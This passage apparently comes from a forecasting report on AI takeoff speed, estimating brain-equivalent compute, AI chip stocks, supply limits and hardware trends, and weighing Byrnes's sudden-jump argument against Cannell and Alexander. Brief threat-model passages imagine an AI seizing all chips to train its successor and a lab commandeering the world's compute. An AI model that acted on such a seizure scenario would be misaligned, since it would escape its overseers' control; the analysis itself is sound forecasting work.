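The assumed utilisation rate matters much less than the brain estimate. At 20% utilisation, the central figure would still be 6 million copies. Running day and night, 12 million copies would work as many hours as 50 million people working 40-hour weeks.

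Memory limits could lower these numbers. At 80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, the whole stock would hold only about 14,000 copies if each had to store its own 180 terabytes of synaptic strengths. But identical copies can share one stored set, which is how companies serve today's models to many users. Sharing would be harder if each copy kept learning from its own experience, as people do.

No single developer has all these chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute. At the central brain estimate and 40% utilisation, OpenAI's chips could run about 680,000 copies. A developer that wanted more would have to rent chips that are now doing other work, such as choosing what people see on social media.

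### Training for a human lifetime

If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years (about 10^9 seconds). The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times as much. Even if a brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the run used about five times as much computation as a brain does in thirty years.

At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, a lifetime's worth of training is also cheap by the standards of AI companies. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would perform the required 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, which would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 10^21 FLOP/s per brain, though, a lifetime would take 10^30 FLOP, which would occupy all 31 million H100-equivalents for more than two and a half years.

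Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons of this kind in 2020 to forecast when AI might transform the economy. Her "biological anchors" report compared the compute needed to train such an AI with several quantities from biology. The smallest was one human lifetime, at about 10^24 FLOP, and the largest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, at about 10^41. She put little weight on the lifetime figure. Her median date was around 2050, which she moved to around 2040 two years later.

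Developers have since used far more than a lifetime of compute. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 lifetimes, and could not do everything an adult can. So the methods behind large language models (LLMs) evidently need much more than a lifetime of compute to match an adult. This is weaker evidence about other methods, because training runs of 10^24 FLOP became affordable for small groups only recently, and few people have tried anything very different from an LLM at that scale.

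If the central estimates are right, the hardware for human-level AI already exists, but the software doesn't. A person's lifetime of learning starts with a brain that evolution has already designed, whereas AI developers have to design the learning system as well as train it.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that LLMs will never do everything people can, and that a different kind of AI will. One of his tests is founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expects the AI that passes to learn roughly as the human cortex does.

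The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks they all use more or less the same learning method. The method can't be very complicated, because the human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex does this, so at least one very powerful learning method is still undiscovered.

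Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run such an AI at human speed and even train it. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what LLMs used in 2022. If GPT-4 is the comparison, that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or a fiftieth of the lifetime figure. Spread over thirty years, it comes to 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range but near the bottom.

Byrnes also expects little warning. LLMs became useful early because they imitate human writing, which gives them a great deal of human knowledge at once. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Few people would pay attention to it until it could do something that LLMs can't. But an AI that could reach human-level understanding could probably go beyond it with more training and a bit more engineering. Byrnes guesses that it would take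 at most 30 person-years of research to get from a system clearly on the way to human-level AI to superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks the new method might take between zero and two years to go from looking irrelevant to superintelligence.

This would be a fast takeoff even if AI never did any AI research. Self-improvement could speed it up further, but Byrnes thinks the most important part would be over by then. He tends to say it might start in 5 to 25 years, without much confidence.

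### Would it really be sudden?

An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a profitable method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he gives examples of inventions that could have come much earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. These don't help him much, since hardly anyone was spending money to look for a better suitcase. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is better, because many able people have looked for a proof and it might still turn out to be short.

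Another reply is based on investment. People who expected gradual progress predicted that AI would attract enormous sums before anyone built superintelligence, while those who expected a small team to build it suddenly had no reason to predict this. The money has also arrived fairly smoothly. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have steadily raised their capital spending by about 70% a year. One AI researcher who answered Byrnes at length counted the investment boom as evidence of about two to one for the gradual view, which would move someone from even odds to about 67%. That ratio may be too high when applied to Byrnes's view, because he expects cheap LLMs to be everywhere by the time the new method arrives.

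The same researcher gave about a 3% chance to the extreme case, in which a team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. They gave a sudden advance worth at least two years of normal progress about a 10% chance of happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance of happening at any point before AI is wildly superhuman. They reasoned that people usually build a bad version of a technology before a good one, and usually first achieve something using a lot of compute and only later learn to do it with less.

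Byrnes answers that a gradual rise needs a bottleneck that keeps the new AI from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of work, but leaves it good enough to be obviously promising. He can't think what that would be. I think the most likely bottleneck is many ordinary engineering problems, which is what LLM developers ran into, but Byrnes thinks those problems are largely peculiar to LLMs.

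Scott Alexander takes a different view in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He describes AI methods as a family tree in which today's chatbots descend from the transformer (the 2017 design behind LLMs), the transformer from deep learning, and deep learning from the neural networks of the 1950s. He thinks human-level AI will probably share at least some of these ancestors. He argues that companies won't risk a new method while the old one still improves with scale. If it stops improving, he expects that they will try existing proposals, and that after a few months of confusion progress will resume from where LLMs stopped, at about the same rate.

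Alexander mainly argues that needing a new method doesn't guarantee that human-level AI is far off. Using the rule of thumb that a wait tends to last about as long as it already has, he gives a 25% chance of an advance as big as the LLM within about three years. But part of his argument supports Byrnes. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and Alexander says most of that time was spent scaling up. Companies have now built the data centres, so they could give a new method enough compute for a brain-sized model almost immediately. If the method got more out of each operation than LLMs do, it isn't clear why progress would continue at the old rate.

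### Retraining and the supply of chips

Soon after GPT-4 came out, some people argued that very large models had made the fastest kinds of foom unlikely. They reasoned, much as Ord does about generation time, that each better design requires training a new model from scratch. They added that training on this scale is hard to hide.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell, who has worked on neuroscience and chip programming, estimated that training a human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. He started from a brain's computation over 32 years and allowed for the slower memory of graphics chips. Each further level of ability would take about ten times as much computation. He assumed that the world had fewer than a million suitable chips, which could together perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. So if training a human-level AI took 10^26 FLOP, even an AI that seized all of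 these chips would need more than a week to train its successor.

Growth in chip supply has long since made this part of his case out of date. OpenAI alone had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. His method still works with newer figures. Here, a tenfold rise in effective compute counts as one year of normal progress, so three of Cannell's levels make a fast takeoff. The table shows the time needed to train three successive models, each with ten times the compute of the last, at 40% utilisation and with no improvement in algorithms.

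| Compute to train the first human-level AI | On OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents | On all 31 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 19 days | 1 day |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5 years | 104 days |

These are minimum times because they leave out the research between one model and the next, and assume that one training run can use every chip and has enough data. The table shows that whether a company can achieve a fast takeoff depends heavily on how much compute the first human-level AI takes. If it takes 10^24 FLOP, a single company already has enough chips for a fast takeoff by scaling alone, but if it takes 10^26, the company also needs much better algorithms.

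Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is lower still, so retraining would hardly slow takeoff in his scenario. He expects a full training run to take a couple of weeks on perhaps ten H100s. Cannell thinks a method that needs so little compute is unlikely to exist. Evolution searched through brain designs for hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar solutions in distantly related animals, and he thinks AI researchers have now rediscovered them. A method thousands of times better would have to be both very different from these and very hard to find.

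Byrnes and Cannell both base their arguments on the brain, but they disagree about whether current AI has already copied what matters in it. Several alternatives to the transformer now perform about as well as it does but not much better, which is some evidence for Cannell's side because it suggests that they all face the same limit. That limit could also come from something they share, such as learning to predict text, in which case a system that learned differently might escape it. AlphaZero is weak evidence for either side because, as Cannell points out, it trained on far more games than any person could play, and Go is so simple that a small network can master it.

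### A later start with more chips

If the missing software arrives later, more chips will be available to run it. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) reports that Epoch AI expects about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times the current number. That would allow ten times as many copies to run straight away and provide ten times the computing power for training their successors. The 19 days in the table above would fall to about 2.

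This assumes that the supply of chips doesn't affect when the discovery happens. If researchers find new methods by running many experiments, more compute will tend to bring the discovery forward, and the surplus won't have time to build up. They would also be more likely to find a weak version of the method first.

Ordinary progress would also make the jump smaller, because an AI that appears in 2028 has to beat the LLMs of 2028, which will have had two more years to improve. Cannell makes a similar point about power, arguing that each year without a foom leaves people better equipped, with better AI of their own, so a newcomer would need a bigger advantage to overtake them.

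The extra chips might also be poorly suited to the new software. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run LLMs as agents, which carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, grew 4.6-fold in the same year that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This came largely from improvements in memory and in the links between chips, according to the Russian press report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). These improvements would probably help a brain-like AI too. But designers are increasingly tailoring chips to one kind of software, and a method that computes very differently might run much less efficiently on them.

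If Byrnes is right about the gaming card, researchers have had enough hardware for years, so a bigger stock of chips would make little difference to how quickly the first superintelligence appears. It would mainly affect how many copies could run afterwards.

### How far software could outdo the brain

Even with plenty of chips, the jump has to stop when the software can't get any better. With hardware fixed, foom requires a 10-billion-fold improvement in efficiency. If the best possible software were only 10,000 times as efficient as the starting software, a fast takeoff would be possible but foom would not.

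James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss this limit in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). One estimate uses the scaling rule that DeepMind found in 2022 when it trained the language model Chinchilla. For a given amount of training compute, a model learns best if its size and its training data grow together, and earlier models had been too big for the amount of data they got. By that standard, a human brain is far too big for a single lifetime of experience, and the ideal would be a brain the size of a honeybee's that learned for a million years.

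A honeybee brain running for a million years would do within about a factor of ten of the computation a human brain does in thirty years. The bee has roughly a billion synapses, a few hundred thousand times fewer than a person, but a million years is more than 30,000 times as long as thirty years.

Tillman doubts the estimate, with good reason. The rule comes from language models learning to predict text, and nobody has tested it on anything like a bee-sized brain with a million years of experience. People also learn a great deal from far less data than LLMs need, which suggests that human learning follows a different rule. A very small network might also be unable to store what a person knows, however long it trained.

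Davidson is more optimistic about how far software could take AI. He thinks an intelligence explosion wouldn't be stopped by a shortage of data, or by AI that does well in the laboratory but badly in the real world. A data shortage would matter here because the honeybee design needs vastly more experience to make up for its small size. A million copies could gather a million years of experience in one year, but only if there were enough worth learning from. Without a better estimate of the limit, it seems reasonable to think that software could become much more efficient than the brain, but not to rely on any particular order of magnitude.

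Yudkowsky and Cannell also disagree about how close a practical computer could get to the theoretical minimum energy use. The answer matters little for a jump that uses existing chips, because data centres can draw far more power than a brain does.

### Signs that this route is opening up

The clearest sign that Byrnes's scenario had become much more plausible would be a model that reached broad adult-level ability from under a billion words, or a similar amount of other experience, using less than 10^24 FLOP. Such a training run would cost around a million dollars at current prices. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, while the largest LLMs train on more than ten trillion.

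Several weaker results could be mistaken for a large, general saving in compute. A small model can do very well by learning from a large model's answers, but then the compute used to train the large model should be counted too. Mastering a single game or type of puzzle with little compute doesn't show that a system can learn other things as efficiently. And since algorithms for predicting text have improved about 2.5-fold a year, a new design that needs a third of the compute represents roughly a year of normal progress. A 1,000-fold saving across many kinds of task would equal more than seven years of progress at that rate.

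The next things to check would be whether another group can repeat the result, which should take weeks if the method needs as little compute as claimed, and whether ability keeps rising when the developers use ten and then a hundred times more compute. Many designs do as well as the transformer in small experiments but not in large ones. If a method kept a big lead at each step, there would be a hardware overhang, which the method's owners could start using within days.

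The absence of such results is only mildly reassuring. According to Byrnes, the method would look like a minor research topic until a year or two, or even less, before superintelligence, and its developers might never release a product. A company could also keep an early success secret. Someone who follows only published results might see no clear sign until the jump was already under way.

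## Counting AI chips and the limits on their supply

By October 2026, chip companies had sold AI chips equal to roughly 40 million H100s. No company publishes this total, so researchers estimate it from revenue and prices. The existing stock determines how much computing power better software could use immediately. How fast factories can add to that stock limits any takeoff that needs more hardware.

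### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the world's AI computing power and reports its revenue every quarter. In the three months to 25 October 2026, its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That is more than double the $51.2 billion NVIDIA (2025) announced for the same quarter a year earlier.

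Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate the number of chips sold from revenue. Some of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from cables and switches, and only 80–85% comes from computing products. Hardware accounts for 95–99% of that share, and software and cloud services for the rest. Using the middle of each range gives about $86 billion in revenue from computing hardware.

The next step is to divide by a price. Epoch AI uses about $43,000 for the B300, which was Nvidia's main product at the end of 2025. At that price, $86 billion buys 2.0 million chips. Each does about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so the quarter's sales come to 5.1 million H100-equivalents. (Epoch AI compares chips at 8-bit precision rather than 16-bit, but the ratio is usually the same.)

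This estimate is probably too low, because nearly $20 billion of the revenue came from Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, which should deliver more computing power per dollar. If they deliver twice as much per dollar as the B300, the total is about 6.0 million.

The same method gives 2.4 million H100-equivalents for the $51.2 billion of a year earlier. Epoch AI's own count for July to September 2025 is also 2.4 million, but both figures use the same prices, so the match confirms only the arithmetic. A better test comes from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell, outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low.

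### Google, Amazon and Chinese chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to TIKR's *Google, Anthropic and OpenAI just locked in Broadcom's Q3 earnings through 2028*. Custom processors usually bring in 65–70% of that revenue, and the bank HSBC expected Google to account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip sales in 2026. At about $12,000 per chip, these figures imply that Google bought 700,000 to 760,000 TPUs, equivalent to 1.6 to 1.8 million H100s. Epoch AI counts about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents, for July to September. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since shipments were rising fast and Broadcom's quarter ends two months earlier.

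Estimates for other companies are less reliable. Epoch AI inferred from Amazon's data centres that the company had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but lowered its estimate to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure (Epoch AI, *Changelog*). For Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, estimates of 2025 production range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Even 800,000 chips would provide only a few per cent of the world's new computing power.

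The table combines these in H100-equivalents. The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI, with Amazon's scaled down to fit its disclosure. The last group's 2026 figure assumes that its sales grew 2.5-fold in a year, like the whole market.

| | July–September 2025 | Latest quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 2.4 million | 5.1–6.0 million |
| Google | 0.8 million | 2.0 million |
| Amazon, AMD and Huawei | 0.55 million | 1.4 million |
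| Total | 3.7 million | 8.5–9.4 million |

Adding the latest quarter to the 31 million or so sold by mid-2026 gives the total of about 40 million.

### Old chips and uninstalled chips

An AI chip probably lasts between three and six years. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, which makes little difference at present. Its tables list only about 1 million H100-equivalents sold before October 2023, so scrapping every chip more than three years old would reduce the 40 million by less than 3%. Retirements would matter far more if sales stopped growing. With flat sales and a three-year lifespan, the stock of chips would level off within three years.

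A more important correction accounts for chips that are not yet running. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and later that year that it needed only weeks. With a delay of one quarter, about 31 million H100-equivalents would have been running in October 2026.

### How fast the supply is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. An older estimate of 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months, covers the period since 2022 and so includes that surge. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before the Rubin chips arrived.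 Sales in the table above rose between 2.3-fold and 2.5-fold in a year, close to the trend.

Higher spending explains most of this growth. The largest cloud companies' capital spending rises 70% a year, and chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which together give 2.2-fold annual growth. Other buyers have recently added to this growth. Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71% in the year to October 2026, while its sales to smaller AI clouds and other businesses rose 195%.

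Quarterly sales are a better early sign than the total stock, which responds slowly. If sales stayed at 9 million H100-equivalents a quarter for a year, the stock would still rise from 40 million to 76 million. Someone who looked only at the total might think the boom was continuing, even though sales had stopped growing.

### Research compute inside one laboratory

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading AI developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. If chips take one quarter to install, 16 million H100-equivalents were running in total, and the five used 38% of them. If installation takes two quarters, about 12 million were running, and the five used half. The figures for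 individual developers are also uncertain, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

These figures include the chips that serve customers. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power for research and training in 2025, which would be about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total. In 2024, most of its research and training computing went to experiments rather than the final training of released models.

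Takeoff speed depends more on the research compute inside the leading laboratory than on the world total, because that laboratory is where AI would help to build better AI. If the number of chips used to recommend social media posts doubled, the world total would rise noticeably, but research at OpenAI would go no faster.

A laboratory can also gain a lot of computing power without anyone making a new chip. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal added about 25% to the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. OpenAI could have increased its research compute by 50% if it had moved half the chips that served its customers to research.

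OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year, and it can't grow faster than the world supply for long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two biggest users start with 20% of the world's computing power. If theirs quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. For their computing power to keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

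### Fabrication and packaging

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips. It prints the processors on silicon wafers and then joins each one to its memory, a step known as advanced packaging. Making the processor takes about two months and packaging takes about another four to six weeks, according to the website Live in the Future. These times assume that the factory has room, and building a new factory takes years.

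Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, but more than 90% of the packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory. The remaining wafers went into other products, such as phone processors, and AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding some of the makers of those products. That may already be getting harder. In March 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reported a shortage of wafers for TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

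Packaging was the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. This bottleneck now seems to be easing. Live in the Future reports that TSMC could package about 60,000 wafers a month in early 2025 and aims for 130,000 by late 2026. According to Cortex Advisory, the market research firm TrendForce reported in June 2026 that the gap between packaging supply and demand would narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year.

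### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it accounted for 52% of the four large designers' spending on components in early 2024 and 63% by the end of 2025.

An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* said memory was the tightest part of the supply chain. Micron, one of the three big memory makers, has said the shortage could last beyond 2026, and SK Hynix has forecast that it will last through 2030. Both companies benefit when worried customers sign long contracts, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion.

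Nvidia's purchases support them, though. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and the company attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. It probably wouldn't commit so much money if it expected memory to become plentiful soon.

The same commitments give a rough idea of future supply. Nvidia expects to take delivery of $203 billion of these orders in the year to January 2028. At its current gross margin of about 75%, that would support roughly $800 billion of sales, or 1.7 times its current annual rate. Nvidia may order more, but these orders are more consistent with spending continuing its recent growth than with a sudden acceleration.

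### Power, buildings and money

A B300 can draw 1.4 kilowatts. A data centre needs 2 to 2.5 times the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also use electricity. Nvidia sold the equivalent of 2.0 million B300s in one quarter, which would need 5.6 to 7.0 gigawatts. Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, was one of the largest in the world when Epoch AI estimated its capacity at about 1.1 gigawatts and its cost at about $35 billion. At that rate of chip sales, Nvidia's customers would have to complete five or six sites of that size every quarter.

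A site of that size typically takes a year or more to build, and a new connection to the electricity grid can take longer, which helps explain why some reports call power the main limit. If that were true everywhere, delivered chips would probably pile up in warehouses. But CoreWeave's installation times fell during 2025, and Nvidia says its largest customers got Vera Rubin systems working in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. This is weak evidence against a power limit, because a company without enough power may order fewer chips.

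Epoch AI also found that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. So electricity supply probably limits particular companies and regions more than it limits the world's total computing power. Developers that can train one model across several sites also need less electricity at any one site.

Money may become a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use savings to keep spending more. Broadcom has brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help finance more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. OpenAI and Anthropic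 had about 3.3 gigawatts between them at the end of 2025.

### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed weaker versions for China, which made up about 15% of its sales while they were legal. The controls probably have little effect on the world's total supply, because buyers elsewhere have been eager to take any chips that Nvidia can't sell to China. But they have a large effect on where the chips go. Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the US and 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

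Smuggling doesn't change this picture much. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An H100 and its share of the server cost about $35,000, so the $3.2 billion gap would buy around 90,000 H100s, well under 1% of the world's stock.

A Chinese developer that found much better software would have fewer chips to run it on than an American developer would. For example, Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

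### How supply can limit a takeoff or feed one

If AI suddenly began to earn enough to pay for any number of chips, the first extra chips would be running about four months later, because making and packaging a processor takes about three months and installing it takes at least a few more weeks. Existing factories would have to make these chips. Only two or three rounds of making and installing chips would fit in a year, even without counting the time needed to train better AI on each new batch.

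The chip supply also limits how much a single laboratory could gain by taking everyone else's chips. Taking over every AI chip running at the end of 2025 would have multiplied OpenAI's computing power by about nine. If the world's stock also grew 2.6-fold over the next year, OpenAI would end the year with about 24 times its original computing power. With a 2.5-fold improvement in algorithms, its effective compute would grow 60-fold, equivalent to less than two years of normal progress.

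A laboratory could go further by putting all its chips into one training run. The whole world's stock at the end of that year, working at 40% of capacity for 100 days, would perform about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP, nearly 300 times as much as the Grok 4 run, the largest known. Better algorithms would raise the gain to about 700-fold, still short of the 1,000-fold that a fast takeoff requires. The laboratory would also have to stop serving customers and running experiments. A takeoff driven by hardware within a year is therefore very unlikely unless software also improves much faster than usual.

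AI software can improve without new chips. If an earthquake or a war stopped production in Taiwan, the supply of new chips would collapse, but about 40 million H100-equivalents would remain. Slower chip sales therefore make a takeoff driven by new hardware less likely, and over time they leave researchers with fewer chips for experiments, but they don't prevent a jump that comes from better software.

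### Which readings would count as a change

Many impressive results only continue the trend. Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, but that put them about 2.5 times above the level of a year earlier, the same growth as the whole market. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes Broadcom's forecast of $21.7 billion in AI chip revenue for its next quarter, a rise of 30%. Four quarterly rises of that size would multiply revenue by 2.9 in a year, only a little above the trend. Another record quarter at Nvidia means little unless its annual growth clearly exceeds the recent rate of about 110%.

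A doubling time of five months, sustained for three or four quarters, would be a real change. On the current trend, quarterly sales would grow from about 9 million H100-equivalents in late 2026 to about 22 million in late 2027. With a five-month doubling time they would reach 47 million, a gap too large for ordinary errors in the estimates to explain. Even this would be only modest evidence of a fast takeoff, because sales grew sixfold in 2023 and AI did not then make three years of progress in one.

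Spare memory and packaging capacity could matter more, provided that demand for chips stayed strong. AI companies could then bid for the 88% of advanced wafers that went to other products in 2025. In theory, existing factories could make about eight times as many AI chips, although the shortage of 3-nanometre wafers suggests the real figure would be much lower. Chip rental prices, which rose about 30% in early 2026, would help to show why the capacity was spare. If they fell sharply while memory and packaging capacity sat idle, the likely cause would be weaker demand.

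The most worrying sign would be a leading developer's research compute growing tenfold in a year, compared with the roughly fourfold growth in OpenAI's total compute. That developer could run far more experiments and train much larger models even if the world's supply of chips stayed on trend. Outsiders might miss this because companies rarely publish how they divide their chips between research and customers.

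## Measuring the pace of hardware progress

Companies can add computing power by buying more chips or by buying better ones. Since 2023, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. If chips began to improve twice as fast, the compute used in the largest training runs would grow about 7.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, which would matter but would be far from a fast takeoff.

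### Moore's Law

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do calculations) on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore described a yearly doubling in 1965 and revised the period to two years in 1975. The law doesn't cover a chip's cost, its power use or how fast data can reach it, all of which matter for AI.

Manufacturers are also finding it harder to pack transistors closer together. TSMC says its A14 process, due in 2028, will fit over 20% more logic into a given area than N2, which was to enter volume production in late 2025. A13, a further refinement that TSMC (2026) announced in April, should follow in 2029 and save another 6% of the area. Together they would raise density by about 28% in four years. At that rate, density would take 11 years to double. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026)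 adds that TSMC does not plan to use High-NA lithography, which can print finer features, on any process before 2030.

The number of transistors in a finished product can still grow quickly, because chip designers put more silicon into each package. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, will have four computing chips side by side, and its successor Feynman will stack them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). But a package with twice the silicon needs twice the wafer area, so adding silicon doesn't necessarily make computing cheaper.

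Despite the slowdown in density, AI chips have improved faster than Moore's Law. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's 2025 GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its 2016 P100. A doubling every two years would have given about 23 times. The GB300 is also 2.3 times as cost-effective as the H100, though TSMC makes both on versions of the same process, so most of that gain must have come from better design and pricing.

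### Doubling times for each kind of progress

| Measure | Recent change | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistor density, TSMC's N2 to A13 | 28% in four years | 11 years |
| Computing speed per chip, since 2015 | 1.6-fold a year | 1.5 years |
| Performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold a year | 1.7 years |
| Performance per watt | 1.4-fold a year | 2 years |
| Memory bandwidth per chip, H100 to Rubin | 6.7-fold in four years | 1.5 years |
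| Link bandwidth per chip, H100 to Rubin | 4-fold in four years | 2 years |
| Lower number precision | About 8-fold from 32-bit to 16-bit | None, because the steps run out |

Performance per dollar is the most useful of these for judging takeoff, since it determines how much computing power a given budget buys. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. The 49% average is uncertain (the 90% interval runs from 36% to 66%), and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which went from 20% of spending in late 2024 to 60% two quarters later. Someone who began measuring in mid-2024 would have concluded that the doubling time had fallen to one year.

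Hardware progress looks slower over a longer period. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. This is close to the 30% used earlier to explain the growth of chip sales. Using 49% instead would account for all of that growth.

Lower precision has been a large source of extra speed. A chip can multiply 8-bit numbers roughly twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and AI models work well with less exact arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that chips ran about 8 times faster on average at 16 bits than at 32, partly because designers had added special circuits for multiplying matrices. At the usual pace, an eightfold gain in speed took seven years. AI developers now use 8 or 4 bits, which leaves little room for further gains from lowering precision.

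Quoting a new chip's speed at lower precision can also make it look better than it is. TweakTown's *NVIDIA shows off its next-gen Vera Rubin Superchip at GTC Washington* lists a rack of Rubin chips at 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 4 bits and 1.2 × 10^18 at 8 bits. Comparing the 4-bit speed with an older rack's 8-bit speed would triple the apparent improvement. Epoch AI avoids this in its price-performance figures by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits.

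Energy efficiency matters most where electricity is scarce. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the doubling time at two years. (The 2026 overview of AI chips gives the same 40% growth rate but a doubling time of 2.7 years. At that rate, efficiency doubles in about two.) NVIDIA (2026) claims that Vera Rubin can deliver up to 10 times as much inference per watt as Blackwell, which is the manufacturer's best case for running models. For training large models of one common type, NVIDIA claims only that Rubin needs a quarter as many chips as Blackwell.

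Memory speed used to improve much more slowly than arithmetic speed. From 2010 to 2023, the speed at which a chip could read its memory doubled only about every four years, so chips spent more of their time waiting for data. More recently, memory has nearly kept up. The H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second and Rubin reads 22, according to StorageReview (2026), while 8-bit arithmetic speed rose about eightfold between the two chips. Epoch AI finds that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips grows at least fourfold a year, but much of that growth comes from selling more chips.

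Chips also have to exchange data with one another. Nvidia's H100 servers link eight chips, each of which can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with the others. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks link 72 chips, with a total of 130 terabytes a second, or 1.8 terabytes a second for each chip. Rubin doubles the rate per chip again. In 2028 Nvidia could use optical links to join as many as 1,152 chip packages. Newer links carry more data, but the delay before a message arrives has hardly improved.

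### What drives the growth of training compute

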